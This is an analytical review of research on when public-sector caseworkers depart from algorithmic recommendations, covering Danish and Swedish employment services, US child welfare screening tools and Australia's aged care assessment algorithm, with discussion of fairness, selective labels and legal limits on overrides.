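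Danish law made these caseworkers put most clients into one of two groups. People who were "ready to work" could supposedly take a full-time job within three months. They had to apply for at least two jobs a week or risk losing benefits for a time. People who were "ready for activation" had some other problem and needed training or other help first. A caseworker needed documents, such as medical records, to put someone in the second group. These could take a long time to arrive, and some clients did not want to be examined. One caseworker described a man who had not worked for eight years and was still officially ready to work. She thought some paperwork must be missing, but she could not move him without it.

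Caseworkers learned so little from the official groups that they added their own labels. They called clients "light" if they were close to getting a job and "heavy" if they were not, whatever their official group. The labels affected how caseworkers approached a client, which colleague took the case and who was invited to a job skills course. Caseworkers used the labels in meetings and conversations and passed them on when a client moved to another caseworker, but one said, "we would never write it down".

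Caseworkers had moral reasons for avoiding blunt labels in clients' files. Clients can read their own files and would not want to see themselves described as "heavy". A label might also remain after the client had changed. One caseworker took over a client whom a colleague had called aggressive and did not find the client aggressive at all. Caseworkers feared that a stranger or a piece of software would treat a rough description, written for one purpose, as a settled fact about the person.

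This limits what a tool can learn from the records. A recent graduate who only needs a job and the man who has been out of work for eight years have the same code. The tool could use other data to tell them apart, such as time since the last job, and Petersen and her colleagues accept that this might capture part of what "heavy" means. They doubt it would capture all of it, because caseworkers also rely on impressions, such as a smell of alcohol or a client's distress when discussing her health. A more basic problem was that the developers often could not tell whether a case had ended with a job, because the most common recorded reason for leaving a group was "other" or a move to another group.

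More records of the same kind would not solve this problem. Suppose a caseworker departs from a prediction because she considers the client "heavy", but doesn't record that reason. When developers use her decision to train the next version of the tool, they can see that she disagreed but not why. Her best-informed decisions may look like random errors to them.

One of the caseworkers had a client, whom Petersen calls Lene, who already found it hard to get up in the morning. Lene had to apply for two jobs a week, but the caseworker told her to apply for only two in the next two weeks and did not report her to the sanctions team. The caseworker said openly that the law did not allow this, but she thought a sanction would make Lene snap. If Lene's file contains no sanction, a tool trained on it could easily learn that she was meeting her obligations.

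Keeping labels out of the file also means that clients cannot see or correct them. The caseworkers' labels included "the lazy" and "the psychopaths", and the word "aggressive" reached the next caseworker without anyone typing it. Leaving such words unrecorded keeps them from software and outside readers, but not from the colleagues who decide how to treat the client. The caseworkers also did not mind that missing data would make the new tool less useful. Seven people at one job centre cannot show how common this is, though similar shorthand probably exists in many offices.

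*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a 2019 workshop where Danish caseworkers from several public services voted on an algorithm's role in four decisions about an imaginary jobseeker with arthritis and early signs of depression. Nine of 23 would let an algorithm decide whether to request her medical records, and the other 14 would accept its advice. On whether to begin an internship gently, 20 of 21 wanted advice and nobody wanted the algorithm to decide. Seven of 21 wanted no algorithm involved in the decision to move her to a less demanding internship because of her health.

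Requesting a medical record seemed the simplest of the four decisions, but later interviews with job centre staff suggested it was harder. A client may take the request as a sign of distrust or a show of power. A caseworker who expects this might wait until the client trusts her, even if the record would be useful now. Flügge and colleagues concluded that caseworkers risk oversimplifying decisions when they consider them in the abstract. Surveys that ask caseworkers whether they would follow a tool's advice may therefore overstate how often they would follow it with a real client.

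### Six reasons for departing

The reasons in these studies fall into six kinds, though a caseworker can have several at once.

| Reason | Example | Claim about facts or values |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The child does not sleep at the home of the parent whose record raised the score | Facts |
| Outdated history | An earlier investigation has already dealt with the family's problems | Facts, if the past no longer predicts harm; values, if nobody should hold it against the family |
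| A different aim | The tool predicts removal within two years, but the team asks whether this report needs an investigation | Values, unless the law sets the aim |
| The client's wishes | A client does not want the job centre to ask for her medical records | Facts about what she wants; values about how much it should count |
| Perceived unfairness | Lene would lose her benefits over applications she could not manage | Values, with a factual belief about what she could manage |
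| Professional standing | A caseworker wants advice but insists that he is still the specialist | Values, about who should decide |

If a caseworker departs from a recommendation because of a fact, others can check whether the fact is true and whether it matters, and the agency may be able to add it to the tool. But making the tool more accurate does not resolve a disagreement about values.

Caseworkers do not always say which kind of disagreement they have, and may not know. In Douglas County, a team screened out a report of child neglect although the score was 19. A caseworker argued that the score missed the nuances of parenting. The boy was not malnourished, he had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and he had eventually got home from school. She presented these as facts that the tool lacked, but a colleague could accept all of them and still want an investigation. They would then be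 disagreeing about how poor a child's care must be before the state should step in, and more data would not settle that.

A caseworker who says "That was in the past" may likewise be objecting on facts or on values. Suppose she learned that families with an old record of this kind face the same risk as families with a recent one. If she would then change her mind, her objection was about facts, but if she would still think it wrong to investigate a mother over something she did ten years ago, it was about values. Where caseworkers record their reasons for departing from a tool, as some in Sweden do, a reviewer could use this test to decide whether to check the evidence or ask if the law allows the caseworker to act on her view.

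Many departures rest on both. Flügge and colleagues describe a woman who had used cannabis heavily for years. Neither the addiction nor treatment for it exempted her from the duty to look for work, but her caseworker registered her as being on sick leave so that she could begin treatment. No tool had made a recommendation, but the reasoning would apply equally if one had. The caseworker expected that otherwise the woman would fail to start treatment, or would miss appointments and lose money, and that prediction could be wrong. She also put the woman's recovery ahead of an immediate search for work, and somebody who shared her prediction could still think that the rule should apply.

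How far a caseworker can act on such reasons depends on the setting. A child protection team has to decide whether a report is serious enough, so the law leaves part of the value judgement to the team. Lene's caseworker said she had no such discretion. New facts, such as a medical record, might have moved Lene into the group with fewer duties, but the caseworker had only her own belief that the duty was too harsh for Lene.

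Professional standing differs from the other reasons because it does not concern the particular client. A caseworker who invokes it may be assuming that trained people judge better than the tool, which researchers can test. Someone who rejects the tool even after it has passed such a test shows what psychologists call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, describes this as preferring human judgement even when the evidence clearly favours the algorithm. A caseworker who departs from a recommendation because she knows about the step-parent is not showing this aversion, but a count of overrides would include both cases.

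### Why caseworkers follow a tool

If a tool is usually better than a caseworker at some judgement, and she has no special information about the case, she will do better by deferring to it. Deference becomes a problem when she has reason to doubt the result and follows it anyway, or when she does not examine the case closely enough to find such a reason.

A heavy workload makes caseworkers more likely to follow a recommendation. To depart from it, a caseworker has to find a fact that counts against it, decide how much that fact matters and perhaps write an explanation, while accepting it may take one click. The Douglas County teams had 12 minutes per report and several people in the room, whereas Polish employment counsellors profiled people alone in about five minutes. In the study by Flügge and colleagues, some Danish caseworkers were responsible for up to 50 people, and some feared that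 a tool's suggestions would provide too easy a way out. One compared using the tool to navigating Copenhagen by GPS, and worried that staff would lose some of their professional skill. If she is right, caseworkers will follow recommendations more readily over time, because those who stop practising their own judgement will also become worse at noticing the tool's mistakes.

Fear of blame, by contrast, discourages some departures more than others. Suppose a child protection worker follows a high score and the investigation finds nothing. The family has had a miserable few weeks, but she can point to the score to defend her decision. If she sets the score aside and the child is later hurt, the score will count against her. She therefore has more to fear from ignoring a high score than from ignoring a low one. This fits the two changed decisions in Douglas County, both of which moved towards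 investigation. In a benefits office, it may be safer to be strict, since an auditor can easily spot a payment to someone above the savings limit.

A Danish caseworker at a workshop imagined a tool that would remind him when a client had completed none of nine internships. He liked the idea but said the advice "should not be archived" because he remained the specialist. Unrecorded advice would also be safer for him to ignore.

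Caseworkers may defer to a tool because they expect a supervisor to overrule them, even if the supervisor has done nothing. The supervisor will then see staff who appear to agree with the tool. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out a report "because of the score", though such worries were rare in the transcripts. Eiermann and colleagues think that the county's established procedure, in which a team works towards consensus, may have helped caseworkers to keep to their own judgment. It probably also helped that caseworkers discussed a report before seeing its score, because people who have already told their colleagues what they think are less likely to change their minds because of a score than people who see it first.

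Caseworkers may also follow a tool because its advice helps them win arguments. Those at the Danish workshop wanted advice they could use to persuade managers to pay for medical records or a client to accept an internship. One imagined telling a client that most people in the same situation had benefited. A caseworker who uses the tool this way is hardly deferring to it, since she already knows what she wants. But she has a reason to cite it when it supports her view and to keep quiet when it does not, so outsiders may think it influences more decisions than it does.

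Caseworkers with automation bias can rely too much on a tool without fear or an ulterior purpose. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the tool gave no warning. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure can increase this over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. Whether answering to a supervisor reduces over-reliance or pushes caseworkers to follow the tool depends largely on what she asks. If she wants reasons for every decision, following the tool takes as much thought as departing from it. But caseworkers can avoid her questions by agreeing with the tool if she asks only about departures, as happened with the Polish software, which required a typed justification for each change.

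### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias, a special tendency to trust machines, in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led the algorithm group to follow the prediction more often, but that group did not do so in the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904). There was also no evidence of automation bias in the third, which used 1,345 civil servants.

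These null results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that officials trust a prediction simply because a computer made it. They are weaker evidence against deference in general, because a participant who ignored the contrary evidence and followed any official-looking prediction would have followed the expert and the algorithm equally. The participants also had no backlog of cases and no supervisor to fear, so the experiments leave out much of what might make a caseworker defer.

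Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their second experiment, they varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

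The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to confirm without a similar group from before the scandal. Civil servants may simply differ from the earlier participants, or they may have guessed what the experiment was about. Being an official is not enough to prevent discrimination, since Danish caseworkers from the ethnic majority favoured Jesper over Ahmed on identical facts.

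Selective adherence would matter even if the tool treated everyone alike. Suppose it recommends refusing 100 claimants from the majority and 100 from a minority, and both groups have equally good cases. If caseworkers override 20 of the majority's refusals and 10 of the minority's, 80 people from the majority and 90 from the minority are left without the benefit. The overall override rate for refusals, 15 per cent, does not show this difference.

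A caseworker could produce such a gap without intending to discriminate. The Douglas County teams examined a score closely only when it contradicted their first impression. If a first impression partly reflects a stereotype, caseworkers will examine scores that confirm the stereotype less closely than other scores. Teaching caseworkers more about a tool's faults might even widen the gap by giving them better objections to the scores they already dislike, unless they also have to look for faults in the scores they agree with.

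## Whether overrides make decisions fairer or more accurate

A caseworker can have a sincere and even true reason for overriding a tool and still make a worse decision than the one it recommended. To learn whether overrides help, researchers have to compare what happened after an override with what would have happened if the caseworker had followed the tool, but they can observe only the first.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

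Suppose a tool recommends a job-search programme for a man, and his caseworker instead lets him look for work on his own. He finds a job within six months, so the override looks like a success, but he might have found one sooner with the programme. If she had sent him to the programme, nobody would know how he would have done on his own. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The data contain outcomes ("labels") only for the option somebody chose, and people choose for reasons related to the outcome.

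Those reasons make the missing outcomes hard to guess. Suppose a tool recommends leaving 100 people to look for work alone. Caseworkers follow the recommendation for 80 of them, and 48 of those find work. They send the other 20 to a programme. To assess the tool, a researcher needs to know how many of the 100 would have found work alone. If the caseworkers had spotted problems that the tool missed, perhaps only 5 of the 20 would have found work alone, for a total of 53. If they had given the places to keen people who asked for them, perhaps 16 would have, for a total of 64. The records would be the same in both cases, even though the caseworkers corrected the tool in the first and misdirected help in the second.

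When chance decides which caseworker a person meets, researchers can estimate how people sent to a programme would have fared if they had searched for work alone. Each caseworker's clients are then alike on average, even in ways that no file records, so lasting differences in results come from what the caseworkers do. The results of a caseworker who lets nearly everybody search alone show what happens to people whom a stricter colleague would have sent to a programme. No caseworker lets everybody search alone, so researchers draw a line through the results of many caseworkers and extend it to estimate what would happen if one did.

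Let $R_j$ be the share of caseworker $j$'s clients who search alone, and $M_j$ the share of those clients who find work. The line is

$$M_j=\beta_0+\beta_1(R_j-1)$$

When $R_j=1$ the last term disappears, so $\beta_0$ estimates the share of people who would find work if all of them searched alone. For example, if $M_j$ is 62 per cent for caseworkers with an $R_j$ of 80 per cent, and 59 per cent for those with an $R_j$ of 90 per cent, the fitted line reaches 56 per cent at an $R_j$ of 100 per cent. To assess a tool, researchers fit the line again using only the people whom the tool would leave to search alone. They have to assume that the line stays straight beyond the caseworker with the highest $R_j$, which is safer when some caseworkers have an $R_j$ close to 100 per cent.

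Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who overrode an algorithm in American bail decisions. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to rely more on relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

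### Sweden's employment service

In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) applied the method to the Swedish Public Employment Service. A newly unemployed person registers online and books a slot for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker will take it. The service allocates slots to caseworkers almost at random. The caseworkers make the decision but don't deliver the help or monitor job searches, so they have little other influence on what happens to a client. Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022.

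The tool uses 26 pieces of information to estimate how likely someone is to find work within six months. It then recommends that the person search alone, get job-search assistance from a private firm, or get more intensive support such as training. Rambjer counts the last two together as programmes. Caseworkers see the recommended category but not the score behind it.

The tool was not very accurate. By the service's own figures, it classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. It relied heavily on postcode statistics because the service had little data on individuals. The outcome data used to train it were also incomplete. A manual check found that 20 to 25 per cent of case files mentioned a job or full-time studies missing from the register. In April 2023 the service replaced the tool with one that it says is 74.9 per cent accurate. A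 caseworker who had just talked to the jobseeker should have had a fair chance of improving on the older tool.

| Tool's recommendation | Decisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| Programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |
| All | 130,705 | 13.5% |

Caseworkers rejected more than half of the recommendations for a programme, which is not visible in the overall rate. But the records have no field for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer had to infer it, often from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker agreed that someone needed intensive support but the programme began in the fourth month, the case could count as an override. The true override rate for these recommendations may therefore be lower.

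Overrides were most common just below the tool's cut-off, where caseworkers rejected about 70 per cent of recommendations for a programme. Their decisions changed smoothly with the score across the cut-off, so the recommendation seems to have made no difference in borderline cases.

#### Need, benefit and employment

Rambjer first asked whether overrides directed programmes to the people least likely to find work without help. If a caseworker is good at identifying them, most of the people she leaves to search alone will find jobs. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better on this measure than the tool did when it left the same share of people to search alone. On average, the employment rate among people searching alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool's ranking.

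The tool beat random assignment by 1.8 points, so caseworkers beat random assignment by only about 0.5. Rambjer writes that caseworkers did 0.5 points worse than random assignment, but her table shows them doing better overall, with 71 per cent of individual caseworkers beating random assignment. The service had also made the tool less accurate by varying the cut-off according to how long people had been unemployed. Without that rule, the tool would have beaten random assignment by 2.8 points, so the rule reduced accuracy by almost as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

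A caseworker may have good reason not to give a programme to the person in greatest need. Suppose a programme would raise one man's chance of a job from 20 to 22 per cent and a woman's from 50 to 65. He needs help more, but she would gain more from it. Rambjer represents the value of giving person $i$ a place as

$$\alpha\,(1-y_i)+(1-\alpha)\,\gamma_i$$

where $y_i$ is the chance of finding work alone, $\gamma_i$ is how much the programme adds to it, and $\alpha$ is the weight that policymakers put on need. If only need counts ($\alpha=1$), the man scores 0.80 and the woman 0.50. If only the gain counts ($\alpha=0$), he scores 0.02 and she scores 0.15. The tool estimates $y_i$ and nothing else. A caseworker who overrides it to give the woman a place does worse on need, but she may get more people into work.

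If caseworkers were doing this successfully, total employment should have been higher where they overrode the tool more. Rambjer compared the clients of caseworkers with different override rates and found that employment was lower where caseworkers overrode more. Her estimate is −0.105, so moving from no overrides to the average rate of 13.5 per cent lowered full-time employment at six months by 1.4 percentage points (0.105 × 0.135). The estimate at twelve months is about half as large and not statistically significant, but she could follow fewer than half of the jobseekers that long. Their earnings over the twelve months were still about 3 per cent lower, a difference that was significant once she allowed for what the tool would have recommended.

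Some of the early loss is to be expected, because people on a course have less time to apply for jobs, and caseworkers put about 13 per cent of people in programmes, compared with 9 per cent under the tool. But the result at six months was similar when Rambjer left out everyone still in a programme, and she attributes most of the loss to caseworkers choosing the wrong people rather than too many. The benefits of vocational or language training could take more than a year to appear, and her data would miss them.

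#### What the recorded reasons add

Caseworkers who overrode a recommendation for job-search assistance had to record why. The table below gives their main reasons for letting the person search alone. The last column compares the share who found full-time work within six months with a benchmark of 55.6 per cent, the estimated rate if everyone had searched alone.

| Recorded reason | Cases | Difference from benchmark (points) |
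|---|---|---|
| Already has some work, or starts a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Likely to find work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Has help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

Overrides made for the first reason are the most clearly useful. Caseworkers had learned of jobs that the tool had no record of, and most of the people concerned were soon in full-time work. People on a company's board did much worse than the benchmark, but the service's rules made them ineligible for a programme. Caseworkers who turned them away were applying a rule missing from the tool, although these overrides count as mistakes under Rambjer's measure of need.

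The results for people who declined the programme are the most troubling, because only about 24 per cent found full-time work. Caseworkers could have insisted on the programme and let another unit consider a sanction. Those who accepted a refusal may have left people without help they badly needed. But reluctant participants might have gained little, and these figures don't show how the same people would have fared if they had taken part.

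Caseworkers who wrote that someone was likely to find work were right more often than chance would suggest. Rambjer takes this as a sign that poor prediction does not explain the whole loss and that caseworkers were pursuing other aims. The evidence is thin, however. Another breakdown covers only 69 such cases. Among clients of caseworkers who did worse than the tool on need, 35 per cent found work, compared with 56 per cent among clients of caseworkers who did better.

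Caseworkers who judged need better than the tool did had 43 per cent of their clients in full-time work at six months, compared with 38 per cent for other caseworkers. They overrode the tool slightly less often than the others and earned about the same. They were not clearly more experienced, so an agency couldn't use length of service to identify its best overriders.

#### Immigrants and natives

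The tool recommended a programme for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of natives. Caseworkers left the figure for immigrants almost unchanged, at 15.3 per cent, and raised the figure for natives to 12.7 per cent. Rambjer concludes that the tool was biased in favour of immigrants and that caseworkers reduced the bias.

Under Rambjer's measure, an allocation is fair if each group's share of programme places is inversely proportional to its average chance of finding work. If natives have an average chance of 60 per cent and immigrants 50, immigrants should be 1.2 times as likely as natives to get a place. But an agency that helps everyone whose own chance is below 20 per cent might find 5 such people among 100 natives and 15 among 100 immigrants. This allocation would count as biased, even though the agency would be right to help three times as many immigrants. Some of the gap Rambjer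 found may therefore reflect real differences in need.

The extra places may also have done natives little good. At the average override rate, natives' full-time employment at six months was about 1.6 points lower. Rambjer reports no effect on immigrants, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally large loss. The overrides gave natives fairer access to something valuable if the programmes help people, but only spread a burden more evenly if the programmes mostly kept these natives from looking for work.

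### The Allegheny tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive tool since 2016 when screening reports about children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that the tool is for general protective service reports, which state law gives the county discretion to investigate or dismiss. The tool estimates the risk that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. For the highest scores, the software recommends an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override the recommendation.

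For a time, a glitch made the software miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed that the score did not fit the call or the family's records.

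This is good evidence that caseworkers can catch some of a tool's errors. It also partly avoids the selective labels problem, because the researchers could compare the displayed score with the correct one without needing to know what happened to the child. But a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, and staff who notice a miscalculated score may miss that kind of error. The comparison also does not measure whether overrides made any child safer.

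In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the same county had relied on the tool alone, the share of children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

A smaller racial gap in investigation rates does not prove that the decisions were better. Suppose an agency receives reports about 100 Black and 100 white children, of whom 30 and 20 are in danger. If it investigates exactly those 50 cases, the gap is 10 points and every decision is right. If it picks 30 children from each group at random, the gap disappears, but on average the agency reaches only 15 of the 50 children in danger and investigates 45 cases where the child is not in danger.

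A racial gap in investigations can also be entirely the result of error. If 20 children in each group were in danger and the agency investigated 30 Black children and 20 white ones, at least ten of the investigations of Black children would have been unnecessary. The Allegheny tool could contribute to this because it predicts whether officials will remove a child from home. If officials used to remove Black children more readily than white children in the same circumstances, a tool trained on those removals will overstate the risk to Black children. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how much harm each group of children suffered, including children whom nobody investigated.

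Other research compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports that, with the tool in use, more of the children whom staff chose to investigate turned out to need further help. Investigators did not see the scores, so the scores could not have prompted them to find more problems. Children whom staff screened out were reported again about as often as before, except those aged four to six, for whom the county had changed its screening rules. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites a finding by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case openings and removals.

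That finding is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because workers using the tool can produce a smaller gap than they did without it and a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone.

### Trials that give the tool to some caseworkers

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign cases to be handled with or without the tool, then compare the results for everyone in the two groups, so they do not have to guess what would have happened to each person. This measures the effect of giving caseworkers a tool they can use as they like. It does not measure the effect of overrides separately, because no group has to follow the tool.

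*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five caseworkers decided whether to investigate reports. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal, but no recommendation. The researchers used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

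Children whose teams had access to the score went to hospital with injuries 21 per cent less often (29 per cent in an earlier version of the paper). This reduction falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068), but an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with the very worst records fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of children with or without the score.

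The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not do it by following the scores, since high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated when teams could see the scores. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 above with it. Teams that could see the score also wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved caseworkers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them think harder about the new report.

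Grimon and Mills could not run a trial of a rule to investigate the highest scores, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. To see whether such a rule would have done better still, they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using the group whose teams had no access to the tool.

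- If the team and the rule agreed about a child, they used the child's actual outcome.
- If the team investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without a visit, which favours the rule.
- If the rule would have led to an investigation and the team decided against one, they reduced the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit.

For a child in the last group with recorded harm $y_i$, an assumed benefit $R$ and a lowest possible level of harm $H$, the estimate is

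$$\max(y_i-R,\;H)$$

For realistic values of $R$, caseworkers using the tool did somewhat better than this generous estimate of how the rule would perform. The difference could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that their freedom to depart from the scores did no detectable harm, rather than that it made children safer. But the rule would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children.

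In the trial, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely than other low-scoring children to be investigated without the tool, but this gap almost disappeared with it. These results are uncertain because only 170 of the children were Black and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

These results do not necessarily contradict the Swedish ones, because the two studies make different comparisons. Rambjer compared caseworkers who had a tool with the tool alone, whereas the main Colorado result compares caseworkers with and without a tool. Caseworkers could do better with a tool than without it and still do worse than if they always followed it. The settings also gave caseworkers different advantages. The Colorado teams read the new allegation, which the tool ignored, and discussed it as a group. In Sweden, one caseworker had a single remote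 meeting and saw only a category.

#### Smaller effects elsewhere

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) evaluated the Douglas County tool in the trial that produced the transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes the evaluation as independent of the tool's developers. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which randomised teams by day rather than by family. A team without the score could therefore discuss a family's first report and a team with the score could discuss its second, making any later difference between the groups harder to detect.

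Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where, by an accident of scheduling, the case management system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the scores led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and choose a less intrusive form of investigation more often. The effects were small and faded with time, and decisions on higher-risk reports did not change. Vaithianathan has led the development of several such tools, including the one in the Colorado trial, so she had no obvious motive to understate their influence.

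*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where officials acted more on the high scores themselves than officials in Colorado did. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and little changed for the others. The highest-risk children also had fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

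In employment services, most tools researchers have studied estimate who is likely to stay unemployed. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, distinguish this profiling from targeting, or selecting the programme that would benefit a person. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2006) tested a targeting tool in Switzerland by giving it to a random subset of caseworkers, who remained free to choose. The caseworkers largely ignored it, and Rambjer reports that their clients' employment did not differ significantly from that of other jobseekers.

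If caseworkers with the tool decide almost exactly as they would have without it, the trial compares two groups that got much the same treatment. It therefore can't show that the tool was useless, or that caseworkers did just as well by overriding it. Rambjer's analysis suggests that the Swedish service lacked a tool designed to estimate who would benefit. The trial does show that such a tool achieves nothing if caseworkers don't use it.

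### Results under a different measure of success

The researchers also disagree about what a good decision is, at least implicitly, because each study has to choose an outcome to measure.

| Study | Measure of success | What a different measure could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rambjer, on need | People left to search alone find work | Some overrides that look like mistakes would count as applying eligibility rules or respecting a refusal |
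| Rambjer, on employment | Full-time work within six or twelve months | Training could look better after several years |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Staff follow wrong scores less often than correct ones | Children's injuries might show no benefit |
| Cheng and colleagues | Smaller racial gap in investigations | A count of missed harm could favour either the workers or the tool |
| Grimon and Mills | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Neglect that never leads to a hospital visit could show a different pattern |
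| Baron and colleagues | Fewer later reports of maltreatment | Families' experience of losing a child to foster care could weigh against the tool |
| Behncke and colleagues | Jobseekers' employment | The quality or duration of jobs could differ even if employment does not |

In the Colorado trial, hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell, but the number of children reported again did not fall significantly. If Grimon and Mills had used later reports as their main measure, as the Northampton researchers did, they would have found no clear benefit. Later reports are also an imperfect measure because they depend on who is watching the child. After a child moves to foster care, there may be fewer reports about her parents simply because she no longer lives with them.

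In Sweden, the same overrides narrowed the gap between natives and immigrants in access to programmes but lowered employment in the short run. A service concerned mainly with jobs would want caseworkers to follow the tool more often, except where they know of a job offer or an eligibility rule that the tool leaves out. A service that puts more weight on equal access might accept the lower employment, though it would first need to show that the programmes are worth having.

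None of these studies covers a decision on a cash benefit with a fixed limit. A claimant whose savings are over the limit may well be healthier and better off if she gets help anyway, so measuring health or income would make even an unlawful override look like a success. To judge such overrides, researchers would have to check a sample of files against the law, including refusals that nobody appealed.

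## When the law forbids an override and when software omits one

Working out how much help an 85-year-old needs at home takes judgement, because it depends on how far she can walk, what her daughter does for her and whether she remembers to eat. In Australia, an assessor visits the older person and enters answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm converts the answers into a funding level. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no legal power to change a level they think is wrong.

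The tool can find a person ineligible for ongoing help at home, place her in the basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or assign her one of eight levels in the newer Support at Home programme. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. A separate algorithm sets her priority for Support at Home.

### The 2023 trial

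In 2021 a royal commission recommended that Australia replace its separate aged care programmes with a single one and create one assessment process. The health department developed the tool in response, and in April 2023 it began a three-month trial that collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released the review under freedom of information law.

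The trial was mainly meant to gather data for building the classification system, so Taylor Fry reviewed the data rather than a finished algorithm. Its opinion was mainly about a system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run any such system that way for a time before letting it set funding. It also gave weight to the possibility that a person would still make the final decision. The review did not cover whether the algorithm would work well enough without that person.

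The data had gaps because assessors used two incontinence scales and a depression scale with under 3 per cent of participants, or fewer than about 660 people for each scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This gap is more worrying because someone with early dementia may walk and talk well but still be unsafe alone in a kitchen.

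Assessors could override the tool's result while it was on trial. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department later defended the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 that informed changes to the algorithm. But Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing revealed that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout, and that the government had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

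These accounts are compatible because the trial tested the questions and supplied data, but apparently nobody tried out the final algorithm under conditions where its result could not be overridden. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, similarly noted in October 2026 that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

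### The Act, the Rules and the manual

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate makes the legal decisions after the assessor has finished. According to the department's papers, the delegate approves access to funded services under section 65 and decides the classification level under section 78. The delegate must decide the level using the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules made under the Act. The department told assessment organisations that rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 does not let anyone recommend or approve an ongoing level other than the tool's.

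The department also prepared an answer for assessors who asked whether the algorithm would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The answer mentioned no exceptions and described how the algorithm works. It first assesses what the person can do, then how well her present arrangements meet her needs, and finally any "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support.

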